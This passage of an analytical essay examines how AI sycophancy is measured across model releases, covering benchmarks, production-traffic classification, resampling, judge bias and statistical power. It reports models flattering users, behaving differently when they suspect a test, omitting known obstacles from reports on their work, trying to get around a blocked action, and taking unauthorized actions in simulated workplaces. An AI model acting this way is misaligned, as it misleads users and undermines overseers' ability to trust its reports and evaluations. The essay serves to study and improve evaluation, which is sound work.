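GPT-5 did better on six of the eight measures, some by a wide margin. This independently supports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 is less sycophantic. But GPT-5 was more likely to accept a framing that it should have questioned, both when the user was at fault and when the prompt was a bare assumption such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". Its score on those assumptions was the highest of all 11 models. Cheng and colleagues had no human replies to those prompts, so they used an arbitrary baseline of 50%, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the two models.

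Users would probably notice the improvements more easily than the decline, because they can see plainer advice and less reassurance in a single reply, while a reply that fails to challenge an assumption just looks helpful.

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) tested three generations of Google's Gemini models on the same 350 prompts. The prompts included demands for praise, false claims from self-declared experts and requests to approve past wrongdoing. A judge model scored each reply for sycophancy from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. The mid-sized Flash model averaged 1.43 in Gemini 2.0, 1.71 in Gemini 2.5 and 1.53 in Gemini 3.0. The best Gemini 3.0 model scored 1.42, almost the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash.

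Sycophancy rose between the first and second generations and fell between the second and third, leaving little lasting change. This is a good reason to distrust a trend drawn from only two releases, including the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

Keough's exact numbers deserve less confidence than the general pattern. The judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the tested models and received the best score. Keough checked whether the judge favored its own generation of models and found a slight bias against them, but could not rule out a conflict for that particular model. The five human raters included Keough and three family members, so Keough treats their ratings as a consistency check rather than independent confirmation.

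### Models from the second half of 2026

Pulipaka and colleagues provide results for much newer models. In FIGS, a language model plays a user who sends the assistant five messages and receives a reply to each. The simulated user adapts to the replies and may repeat a request, cite personal experience or gently push back. In one example, an employee anxious about a performance review presses the assistant to justify manipulating test data.

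A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 4 for sycophancy, and anything above 1 counts as a failure. A score of 2 means the assistant made a limited concession, such as a flattering clause that someone could delete without changing the advice. The judge separately scores whether the assistant responded properly to the user's feelings, so an assistant doesn't fail for sycophancy just because it was kind.

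Of the eight models, Grok 4.6 failed the fewest of the 390 sycophancy scenarios (26.2%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash failed the most (64.4%). GPT-6 Astra had the second-lowest rate at 27.4%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed 42.3% and GLM 5.3 failed 55.1%. About a third of the failures were severe. These results show that developers had not solved the problem by September 2026, at least for conversations in which the user keeps pressing.

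The FIGS results don't show how often these assistants flatter people in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues deliberately chose difficult scenarios. They wrote two versions of each scenario, and if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed on only one, they kept that one. This raises the failure rates, probably most of all for DeepSeek. The results also don't show a trend, because the study didn't test earlier models on the same scenarios. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic model in ELEPHANT and Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most sycophantic in FIGS, but because the tests differ, this is almost no evidence that Gemini got worse.

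Grok 4.6 scored low on sycophancy but failed 26.4% of the 110 scenarios about responding to the user's feelings, while the other seven models each failed at most 5.5%. A benchmark that measured only sycophancy would have ranked it first but would not have shown how often it was cold.

Pulipaka and colleagues also reran part of SycEval on a mid-2026 model, GPT-5.6 Luna, using 400 questions. SycEval's original grader, GPT-4o, flagged 93 of the replies to the most forceful objection as sycophantic. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same replies and flagged only 40, of which GPT-4o had also flagged 29. The researchers read 20 of the replies that Gemini had flagged but their own judge had cleared. In nine, the model had properly corrected a mistake, and in the other 11, it had kept its correct answer but Gemini had misread the reply.

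Changing the grader therefore lowered the measured rate from 23% to 10%, even though the model stayed the same. Someone who used the old grader for last year's model and the new one for this year's could have reported that sycophancy had fallen by more than half.

### What a trustworthy trend would need

Researchers have to use the same prompts and the same judge for every release in the series. But keeping an old judge forever isn't ideal, because GPT-4o seems to have made many mistakes when grading a newer model's answers. The best solution is to save every reply, so that when a better judge becomes available, researchers can rescore the whole series, including replies from retired models. They should also keep some prompts private.

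An assistant may behave quite differently in the finished product than in an API test. In Keough's study, telling the models to challenge false premises cut the average sycophancy score from 2.21 to 1.16. That was a bigger change than the 0.74-point rise from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5 measured without added instructions. In FIGS, an instruction to put accuracy first reduced the failure rate of Gemini 3.8 Flash from 64.4% to 7.4%. A company could therefore make its assistant much more or less sycophantic by rewriting the system prompt, and an API test without that prompt would not detect the change. Syco-bench addresses this by testing models both with and without the system prompt from the company's web interface.

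The series should report several forms of sycophancy separately. GPT-5 gave plainer advice but accepted doubtful assumptions more often, and a single average would have hidden that increase. For questions with no right answer, the series also needs a human baseline, preferably from more than one source. The people in ELEPHANT's baseline were mostly Reddit users, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline reflects Western and American norms.

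Even a well-designed benchmark needs many conversations to detect a modest change. Suppose the true rate of sycophantic replies falls from 9% in one version to 7% in the next. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. These choices correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 from the normal distribution, and the number of independent conversations needed for each version is

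n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.09 × 0.91 + 0.07 × 0.93) / (0.09 − 0.07)² ≈ 2,900.

The difference between the rates is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of conversations.

| Old rate | New rate | Conversations needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | about 385 |
| 20% | 15% | about 900 |
| 9% | 7% | about 2,900 |
| 9% | 8% | about 12,200 |

Giving both versions the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, because almost any model will flatter in response to some prompts. If the two versions' results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, comparing 9% with 7% takes only about 1,450 prompts.

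An imperfect judge increases the number of conversations needed to detect a change. In ELEPHANT, the judge's labels matched the majority of human raters at least 83% of the time. If a judge correctly labeled 83% of sycophantic replies and 83% of the others, it would mistake so many non-sycophantic replies for sycophantic ones that true rates of 9% and 7% would appear as about 22.9% and 21.6%. Detecting that smaller gap without matched prompts would take about 15,600 conversations per version.

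By this standard, ELEPHANT's 3,027 advice questions are just enough to distinguish a 9% rate from a 7% rate with a perfect judge, but far too few with a realistic one. The 390 sycophancy scenarios in FIGS would usually detect a fall from 40% to 30%, but they would detect a fall from 9% to 7% only about 18% of the time if they were independent samples.

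## What developers measure in real conversations

Benchmarks test assistants on prompts that researchers choose. Developers can also see what people ask, so they can estimate how often an assistant flatters its users in everyday use. The three main methods are to classify real conversations, to have a new model rewrite the end of old conversations, and to have a new model continue conversations in which an older one was already flattering someone. The first comes closest to measuring what users experience, but it works only once users have the model. Developers can use the other two before release.

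### Classifying production traffic

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) shows how classification works. Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier then picked out conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. It left out requests for facts or general opinions. The classifier selected about 38,000 conversations, or 6% of the filtered sample, and Anthropic sorted them into nine subjects.

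Another automatic classifier judged sycophancy by whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly. In one common failure, Claude agreed that someone else was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. In another, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they asked it to.

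Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of all conversations, so they accounted for a third of the sycophantic ones. The rate across conversations on all other topics, including spirituality, was about 6.8%. Anthropic decided to work on relationships first because they produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations, even though the rate was higher for spirituality.

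Anthropic partly attributes the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations to pushback from users. People pushed back in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other subjects. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But if pushback has the same effect in every subject, the extra pushback explains only about half a percentage point (6% of conversations times 9 points) of the roughly 18-point gap between relationships and other subjects. Anthropic's other explanation, that Claude hears only one side of the story, may matter more, or pushback may increase sycophancy more in relationship conversations than in others.

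The pushback figures also don't quite fit the overall rate. If about 16% of conversations include pushback, sycophancy rates of 18% with pushback and 9% without it imply an overall rate of about 10.4%, and rounding doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic may have averaged the subjects differently or used slightly different sets of conversations. The discrepancy is small, but about as large as the year-to-year changes that someone tracking the rate might want to detect.

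### How to read the 9%

The 9% rate applies only to conversations where people sought personal guidance. These were about 6% of the filtered sample, so roughly one conversation in 190 in that sample involved sycophantic guidance. The study doesn't measure how often Claude overpraised a draft or a business plan when the user wasn't asking for personal advice.

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the automated grader and acknowledges that the model may have miscategorized some conversations. Staff refined the grading instructions and checked a small number of results by hand, using conversations that users had given them permission to read. Even a fairly accurate grader can distort a low rate. If a grader catches 90% of sycophantic conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the others, a measured rate of 9% would mean a true rate of about 4.7%, and about half of the flagged conversations would be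 false alarms.

The errors may also differ by subject. Whether a partner is gaslighting someone is at least a question of fact, but how much an assistant should challenge a person's interpretation of a spiritual experience is harder to judge. Some of the 38% for spirituality could reflect the grader's standard for how much an assistant should disagree. A grader from the same model family as the assistant may also miss the same things, especially criticism that Claude never offered.

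The measured rate also depends on whether developers count conversations or individual replies. Anthropic counted conversations, while OpenAI's live measurements for GPT-5 used a random sample of replies. If each reply in a conversation has an independent 1.9% chance of being sycophantic, about 9% of five-reply conversations will contain at least one sycophantic reply, and about 17% of ten-reply conversations will. Sycophantic replies probably cluster in the same conversations, which would weaken the effect, but the rate per conversation can still rise just because people talk for longer.

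Anthropic also notes that Claude's users don't represent the general population, and that transcripts alone can't show what people did with the advice. A flattering reply therefore counts the same whether the user ignored it or ended a marriage because of it.

### When people change what they ask about

The overall sycophancy rate can change even if the assistant behaves as before, for example if relationships grew from 12% to 20% of guidance conversations while the rate for each subject stayed the same.

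| Subject | Sycophancy rate | Share before | Share after | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 25% | 12% | 20% | 3.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Everything else | 6.8% | 88% | 80% | 6.0 points | 5.5 points |
| All guidance | | 100% | 100% | 9.0% | 10.5% |

The overall rate rises from 9% to about 10.5%, and someone who saw only that figure might conclude that Claude had become more sycophantic.

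The same effect can hide a real improvement. If the rate for relationships fell from 25% to about 18% while their share grew to 20%, the overall rate would stay at 9%, even though Anthropic had cut sycophancy by more than a quarter in the subject it was working on.

Developers can correct for this by applying each period's rates to the same fixed mix of subjects, as demographers do when they compare death rates in countries with different age structures. The adjusted rate shows whether the model is responsible for the change. The unadjusted rate is still worth publishing because it measures how much sycophancy users encounter. In the first example, more people would in fact be getting flattering advice about their relationships.

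This is a practical problem for ChatGPT, whose consumer use has shifted from work toward advice. That shift could have raised the sycophancy rate across all ChatGPT conversations even if the models didn't change.

### Resampling old conversations with a new model

Resampling avoids this problem by giving two models the same conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how the company did this before releasing GPT-5.5. It took recent conversations broadly representative of how people used GPT-5.4 Thinking and removed identifying details. GPT-5.5 then wrote a new final reply for the assistant in each one. An automatic grader labeled the new replies, and OpenAI used the results to estimate how often GPT-5.5 would misbehave if people used it in the same way. For example, it estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies might violate OpenAI's harassment policy before any other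 safeguards acted on them.

A developer could use this as a leading indicator of sycophancy, because it can reveal a rise before any user has the new model. An outside group can't easily do the same because it doesn't have the conversations.

OpenAI checked its resampling method by having GPT-5.4 Thinking regenerate its own replies and comparing the rates with those in the originals. They should have been about the same, but some differed considerably. OpenAI attributes such errors partly to changes in traffic and grading over time, and partly to the difficulty of recreating the original context. In earlier research, OpenAI could still predict whether a new model would cause a very large increase. Resampling therefore seems more useful for detecting a problem like the April 2025 update than for measuring a small drift.

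Removing personal details from conversations can distort the results. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often, but suspected that removing these details had produced false positives. Measurements of sycophancy might be distorted even more, because a grader may need to know about someone's work or family to judge whether the assistant's praise was deserved.

Encouragingly, developers can sample enough conversations to detect small changes in behavior. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI resampled 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior (0.063% of tasks), compared with 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. With the same number of conversations for each model and an accurate grader, a developer would detect a fall in sycophancy from 9% to 8.5% about four times in five.

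Chat should also be easier to resample than coding, because a conversation about something like a breakup usually involves no tools. OpenAI had to build a simulator for the tools that Astra used. A judge asked to pick out the genuine record chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where perfect realism would give about 50%. OpenAI has applied resampling to disallowed content, deception and the behavior of coding agents, and the method could also be applied to sycophancy.

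The main weakness of resampling for this purpose is that the new model writes only the last reply, after a conversation between the user and the old model. If the old model had already warned someone twice against quitting a job, the new model would reply with those warnings in front of it and may look more candid than it is. Resampling would also miss a conversation in which the new model flattered the person from the start, and the person then became more confident and asked for more.

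### Prefilling with conversations that went badly

In prefilling, developers deliberately have a model continue a conversation that another model started. To test its new models, Anthropic found real guidance conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. It gave part of each conversation to a new model, which read the earlier replies as its own, and graded what the new model wrote next. Claude tries to be consistent within a conversation, so the new model has to overcome those earlier replies as well as the user's expectations.

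Before this test, Anthropic had trained the new models on invented relationship scenarios. The scenarios were based on ways people had pushed back in real conversations, such as criticizing Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's constitution.

On the stress test, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations. Opus 4.7 and another new model, Mythos Preview, also did better across all guidance conversations. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. An older model, Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

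The rate on this test halved, but the 25% rate for relationships in everyday use may not have fallen as much. The stress test uses conversations that had already gone wrong, and people who click the feedback button may differ from those who don't. To find the new everyday rate, Anthropic would have to classify a fresh sample of Opus 4.7's conversations.

Testing a new model only on conversations where an old model failed can make the new model look less sycophantic than it is. Suppose each model gives in to the user in 500 of 1,000 difficult conversations, and whether one gives in is unrelated to whether the other does. If developers test the new model on only the old model's 500 failures, it will give in about 250 times. Because the old model gave in all 500 times, sycophancy will seem to have halved.

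Running the old model again helps if its failures were bad luck, because it will then also give in about 250 times, but not if it has consistent weak spots, because it will fail on nearly all 500 again. Anthropic describes grading models on new replies, which should correct for luck. Its conversations came from several earlier models, which reduces the effect of any one model's weak spots, but Anthropic doesn't say what share came from Opus 4.6. Huang and Cai's finding that post-training changes which questions a model gives in on suggests that weak spots change between versions. A fairer test would also run Opus 4.6 on conversations where Opus 4.7 failed.

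The improvement is probably real, since it appeared in two new models and extended beyond relationships, the subject of the training scenarios. Its size is much less certain. Anthropic also says it can't tell how much the new training data contributed, because many other things changed between the models and it had no version trained without that data. Not knowing the cause matters less to users, who care whether the model flatters them, than to anyone predicting whether the same training would work again.

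When a developer classifies real conversations and uses the results to train and test its next model, a figure about today's assistant can be a leading indicator for the next one. Once Anthropic knew that a third of the sycophantic guidance was about relationships, it had a reason to change the training data. A developer that publishes rates by subject also gives outsiders some idea of where the next model is likely to improve, but the failures it chooses not to work on could stay the same or get worse.

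### OpenAI's figures for GPT-5

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophancy in real conversations had fallen by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. It also reported that GPT-5 scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, down from GPT-4o's 0.145. The version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering did slightly better, at 0.040.

OpenAI made these comparisons against the latest GPT-4o, from after the April rollback, so it didn't exaggerate the improvement by using the worst version as the baseline. The main model's test score fell by 64%, so the two methods agree fairly well.

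The test score is weaker evidence than the live result because OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 to lower a sycophancy score. It took conversations representative of production traffic, scored the model's replies for sycophancy, and made that score part of the reward. Such training should lower the score on a similar test even if some of the improvement doesn't carry over to other situations. The live result came from what real users happened to ask, although the grader may have defined sycophancy the same way as the training did.

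The live figures are also only relative. A 69% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of replies to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%, and OpenAI didn't publish the underlying rates. It called the measurements preliminary and gave no margins of error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that early A/B tests are fairly small, so the company's estimates for rare behaviors have wide error bars. Sycophancy is probably common enough for this to matter less, but readers can't check without the rates.

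### The cards after GPT-5

OpenAI's later system cards contain no comparable figure. The table shows what the cards include instead.

| System card | Published | Sycophancy | Closest related result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Test scores and live reductions | Deception, measured separately |
| GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | November 2025 | No section | Emotional reliance: Instant slightly worse than the October version of GPT-5 |
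| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | No section | Deception on typical ChatGPT prompts: some kinds more common than with GPT-5.4 Thinking, others less |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | No section | Emotional reliance: a decline that wasn't statistically significant |
| GPT-5.6 | 2026 | Not in the contents list | Emotional reliance |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | No section, including in the appendices on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and the agents called dots | Emotional reliance: better than GPT-5.6 Sol |

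The results for GPT-5.1 Instant are the most interesting of these because OpenAI had made that model more conversational. OpenAI found that it did slightly worse on emotional reliance than the October version of GPT-5, both on difficult test conversations and in early live measurements, though the live difference was too uncertain to establish a decline. A sycophancy score would have been especially useful here because it could have shown whether the friendlier model also agreed with users more.

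The same card shows why a developer should publish both kinds of result. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the emotional-reliance test, but clearly better in live use. OpenAI's difficult test conversations are typically very long and contain bad replies from past models, much like Anthropic's stress test. A model can become worse at recovering from such conversations even as it gets better at avoiding them. OpenAI reported a similar difference between test and live results for GPT-5.5 Instant and said it would investigate after launch.

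OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasizes the models' professional work, scientific ability and lower costs rather than sycophancy. The system card highlights quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* include one finding close to sycophancy, which is that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. A user who is told that a task went smoothly, but not that a file was missing, gets a more pleasing account than the facts warrant. But the omission might also come from carelessness or brevity, and the highlights alone don't show whether OpenAI measured sycophancy in conversation.

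Anthropic says it has also begun using its system cards to track whether Claude's guidance is honest and preserves users' autonomy, which it considers more nuanced questions than sycophancy. Tracking these could reveal some failures that a sycophancy rate misses, such as advice that leaves out an option the user would dislike. But readers can't tell from the new measures whether sycophancy has decreased unless Anthropic also keeps publishing the sycophancy rate.

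### Why scores from different cards don't form a series

The figures above measure different things, so they can't show which company's assistant flatters people more. OpenAI's 0.052 is a score on messages chosen because they could draw out a bad reply. Anthropic's 9% is a share of ordinary guidance conversations, and the later halving was measured on conversations that had already gone wrong.

Scores from the same company can be almost as hard to compare. OpenAI warns against comparing its cards directly, but the same problem can arise within a single card. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get around a blocked action in 5% of trials. On September 22, it reported 7.3% for the same model on a slightly updated version of the test. If the second figure had come from a new model's card, it would have looked like a 46% increase in bad behavior.

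Even for emotional reliance, which OpenAI has continued to measure, the scores don't form one continuous series. In 2025, the company graded the final reply in a fixed conversation. By April 2026, it was using simulated users who respond to the model and counting the share of all the model's messages that complied with policy. The new method is probably better, because problems can develop gradually over a long conversation. But a score of 95% under one method is weak evidence of what the same model would score under the other.

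The baseline model can also change while keeping the same name. OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant between August 15 and October 3, 2025, and reported 65–80% fewer undesired responses in sensitive conversations. GPT-5.1 Instant did better on emotional reliance than the August version but slightly worse than the October one. Whether it improved on GPT-5 therefore depends on which version it is compared with, so readers need both comparisons, which OpenAI reported.

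Ratios between successive models are easier to combine than raw scores. If one system card shows that model B is half as sycophantic as A, and the next shows that C is 80% as sycophantic as B, then C is about 40% as sycophantic as A. This works only if both tests cover similar forms of sycophancy and use the same version of B. OpenAI usually compares a new model with the latest version of the old one, so the two cards often use different versions of B. The errors also compound. If each ratio could be off by 20% in either direction, C could be anywhere from 26% to 58% as sycophantic as A.

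A developer could solve much of this by retesting the same older model, unchanged, for every new system card. This would add little to the testing OpenAI already does for each release.

### What a missing figure means

Worse results could explain why OpenAI published no sycophancy score after GPT-5, since a company would prefer not to publish a bad number, especially on a problem that had already embarrassed it. But the GPT-5 score responded to a specific failure a few months earlier, and OpenAI may never have intended it as a regular measurement. GPT-5 may also have scored too well on the old messages for them to be useful for comparing newer models.

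OpenAI often explains why it drops a test. In the GPT-6 Astra card, for example, it says it dropped two older tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models do almost perfectly on them. It gives no such explanation in the GPT-5.1 addendum, the first card in the table without the sycophancy figure. That makes the omission a little more suspicious, although the addendum is short and covers only a standard set of safety tests.

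However, OpenAI has published unflattering results in the same cards, including declines on emotional reliance, graphic violence and sexual content. If it were determined to hide bad results, it would probably have left out some of these.

Suppose a developer would stop publishing a sycophancy score 60% of the time if sycophancy had risen, and 45% of the time if it hadn't. Someone who thought a rise was 50% likely should then raise that estimate to only 57% when the developer stops publishing. These percentages are guesses, but the second can't be very low, since companies frequently replace their tests. OpenAI stopped after publishing a good score, which is weaker evidence of a rise than stopping right after a bad one would have been.

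A journalist or regulator could learn more by asking OpenAI to run the messages it used in August 2025, which it presumably still has, on GPT-5 and its current default model with the same grader. The result would extend a series that now has a single comparison, though it wouldn't fully cover newer forms of flattery. Since the test would take little effort, a refusal would be stronger evidence of a problem than the missing section is.

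## How a measured rate can fall while the behavior stays

A lower sycophancy score can mean that an assistant flatters people less, but it can also mean that the developer trained for the test, that the judge missed more sycophancy, or that the model recognized the test and behaved differently. These explanations are hard to tell apart in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports markedly lower sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6. But discouraging replies were slightly more common, the model remarked much more often that it might be in a test, and the judge was another Claude model.

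### Training on the test's style of prompt

Developers can train an assistant on thousands of exchanges in which a user insists on a wrong answer and the assistant doesn't give in. The model may learn only how to handle that kind of message. It would then correct someone who writes "I think the answer is B", but someone who asks about quitting a job to trade currencies, and clearly hopes for encouragement, may still get five advantages and a brief mention of the risks. Because nothing in that reply is false and the user never pushed back, a test of whether the assistant gives in to wrong answers would not detect the sycophancy.

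Ye and colleagues expect fixes to transfer poorly between forms of sycophancy, since training a model to resist direct challenges doesn't help when there is no challenge. They cite a 2025 experiment by Vennemeyer and colleagues, who changed how much a model agreed with users separately from how much it praised them by altering its internal activity. A fix could therefore reduce one and not the other, although altering a model's activity is not the same as training it.

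A fix that lowers the sycophancy rate on new questions may still leave other forms of sycophancy in place. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trained models on three sets of questions and tested them on a fourth, but in both training and testing the user openly favored a wrong option. Success on such a test shows that the effect of training extends to new subjects, but it is much weaker evidence that the model will avoid selective framing or praise for a bad poem.

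A developer could lower a measured sycophancy rate without changing the model, because even small changes to a test's wording can affect the score. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) varied the scripted objections in SycEval, the benchmark of factual pushback. Small open models agreed with an objection 14 to 50 percentage points more often when it named an answer ("I think the answer is B") than when it only expressed doubt. Moving the instruction about answer format from the objection to the original question raised the rate of caving by 19 points in one model and lowered it by about 8 in another, on the same 36 questions.

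The way a test samples replies can exaggerate progress too. Gupta and colleagues drew 20 replies per question, because a model that caves in 20% of its replies will still hold firm in its most likely one. If training cut caving from 60% to 40% of replies on every question, a test that scored only the most likely reply could show a fall from 100% to zero.

One check is to reword the test items and keep everything else the same, as *SyPS* does when it applies one judging rubric to several versions of a prompt. Suppose a model's rate falls from 30% to 10% on the familiar wording, but only from 30% to 25% on the new wording. Three-quarters of the improvement is then specific to the familiar wording.

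A harder check also changes the form of sycophancy being tested. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, Sonnet 5 lied 3.1% of the time, the lowest rate among the Claude models Anthropic compared and down from 13.3% for Sonnet 4.6. But *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found that Sonnet 5 switched to an answer the user suggested 78% of the time, compared with 21% for Claude Opus 5. Half of those suggestions were correct, so many of the switches were improvements. The study didn't include Sonnet 4.6, so it doesn't show whether Sonnet 5 had improved, but few people would have predicted the 78% from the MASK score.

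### A judge with the same tastes

A judge model can miss flattery that it would have written itself. If it misses the same share in every model, the measured rates will be too low but the trend will still be right. But the measured rate can fall without any change in behavior if a newer model's flattery is closer to the judge's own style than the older model's was. This could happen if a developer trains on text or grades from the judge's model family.

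Suppose two models each flatter users in 20% of replies. A judge catches 90% of the older model's flattery, which is obvious, but only half of the newer model's, which is subtler. The measured rate falls from 18% to 10%, although users get as much flattery as before.

To evaluate Sonnet 5, Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to judge about 2,900 test sessions per model, and Mythos Preview was also one of the models compared. The judge scored sycophancy as excessive praise or validation of bad ideas, so the score depends on what the judge considers excessive. A more descriptive question relies less on the judge's standards. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), for example, uses GPT-4o to classify whether a reply accepts or challenges the user's premise. GPT-4o often accepts dubious premises itself, but it may still recognize when another model does.

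A judge's agreement with human raters is only partly reassuring. Pulipaka and colleagues compared the judge for FIGS, their benchmark of longer conversations, with human labels on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The judge scored 0.75 on the validation examples and 0.63 on a separate test set, while people agreed with one another at 0.60 on the validation set. GLM-5.3-Flash, the judge, came from the same family as one of the tested models, GLM 5.3, but it failed that model in 55% of the scenarios, so it showed no obvious favoritism. Gupta and colleagues' judge scored 0.70 against the majority of four annotators, and 0.93 on replies that all four labeled the same way. Judges seem to do best on cases that people find easy, which rarely include subtle flattery.

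To expose a shared blind spot, people should read replies that the judge passed, since these include any flattery it missed. In the example above, if the judge raised no false alarms, a sample of 200 passed replies would contain about five flattering ones for the older model and about 22 for the newer one. A judge from another company could do a first pass more cheaply, but it may share some of the same biases.

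### A system prompt that fixes only one version

A company can reduce sycophancy in its own app within a day by rewriting the system prompt, but this doesn't change how much the same model flatters people in a companionship app that uses it through the API.

Some instructions reduce sycophancy much more than others. Pulipaka and colleagues' detailed prompt about accuracy reduced sycophancy failures by 24 to 57 percentage points in all eight models they tested. *SWAY* (2026) tested a short instruction not to be sycophantic or let the user's premise influence the answer. It left sycophancy largely unchanged overall and increased it in some models. Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus responded best but still showed some sycophancy.

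The reverse can also happen, when training makes the model less sycophantic but a memory feature or a chatty persona brings the flattery back in the app. Published tests may not reveal this. Anthropic focused on testing Sonnet 5 under a variety of system prompts, rather than on testing the Claude app. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for deception without the standard prompt it includes in its own products to prevent deception.

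Instructions can also change how large an improvement looks. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces for unauthorized or damaging actions, rather than sycophancy. Without the policy on asking for confirmation, which users get by default, GPT-5.6 Sol had bad outcomes in 18.8% of cases and its successor, Astra, in 3.4%. With the policy, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Sol's rate was therefore 5.5 times Astra's without the policy and 2.7 times with it.

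A developer can separate the effect of a new model from the effect of the app's instructions by testing the old and new models both with and without those instructions. Comparing the old model without them to the new model with them would attribute the instructions' effect to the new model.

### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognizes a sycophancy test might be franker during the test than with ordinary users. In Anthropic's automated tests, Sonnet 5 showed nontrivial signs of suspecting a test in about 6% of transcripts, substantially more than earlier models did. These transcripts generally involved the most extreme scenarios, such as overt fraud. Anthropic says this awareness has had only modest effects on behavior so far.

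Suspicion of being tested, voiced at that rate, could explain only a small fall in measured sycophancy. If a model flattered users in 20% of test conversations and then behaved perfectly in a representative 6% of them, its rate would drop to 18.8%. But a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Anthropic looked for signs of recognition in Sonnet 5's internal activity. These signs distinguished wholly invented scenarios from real sessions, but not scenarios that Anthropic had built from real sessions. The real sessions in the first comparison all involved coding, so some of that difference may come from the subject matter.

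Evaluation awareness seems to be more common in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.5, at least in some settings. Apollo Research found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Astra's rate was 50.6% at maximum effort. Because of these high rates and the short testing period, Apollo didn't consider Astra's low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence about its alignment either way. The tests covered strategic deception and sabotage, so they don't show how often Astra recognizes a sycophancy test. A simulated opportunity to falsify research data probably looks more like a test than a question about a difficult sister does.

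Shapira, Cheng and Orgad provide the closest direct evidence on sycophancy. They gave four models factual questions along with a user's mistaken belief. In one condition, they told the model that the user would see its answer and could respond. In the other, they told it that only an independent grader would see the answer. In both, they said the model would be scored only on correctness. The mistaken belief swayed the models by about the same amount in both conditions, and a separate check showed that the models understood who would see the answer.

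This is fairly good evidence that awareness of a test doesn't eliminate factual sycophancy, since the models still deferred to the user when they knew someone was grading them on accuracy. But because the models knew about the grading in both conditions, the experiment can't show whether they would have deferred more in an ordinary chat. It also didn't cover praise or personal advice.

In OpenAI's simulation of Astra's coding work, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol across all tasks, and 57% fewer when OpenAI dropped every task in which either model had shown awareness, so stated awareness didn't explain the improvement. Developers could run the same check on a sycophancy test, but it would catch only the suspicions that a model writes down, and Astra's written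 reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's did.

A stronger check would compare the test result with real conversations after launch. If sycophancy halves in the test but barely changes in use, the model may be recognizing the test, or it may have been trained on similar prompts. Tests built from real conversations would help separate these explanations, because a model should find them harder to recognize as tests.

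### Overcorrection and paired items

Many sycophancy tests include only users who are wrong, so an assistant that agreed with nobody would get a perfect score. A paired test asks each question twice, once with a user who is right and once with a user who is wrong, and gives credit only if the assistant handles both correctly. The table shows four invented assistants, assuming that success on one version of a question is independent of success on the other.

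| Assistant | Corrects wrong users (one-sided score) | Confirms right users | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with everyone | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Disagrees with everyone | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Doubts users too readily | 98% | 60% | 59% |
| Usually checks the facts | 90% | 90% | 81% |

The one-sided test ranks the third assistant above the fourth. But if users are right four times out of five, the third will wrongly reject or accept about 32% of their claims, and the fourth only 10%.

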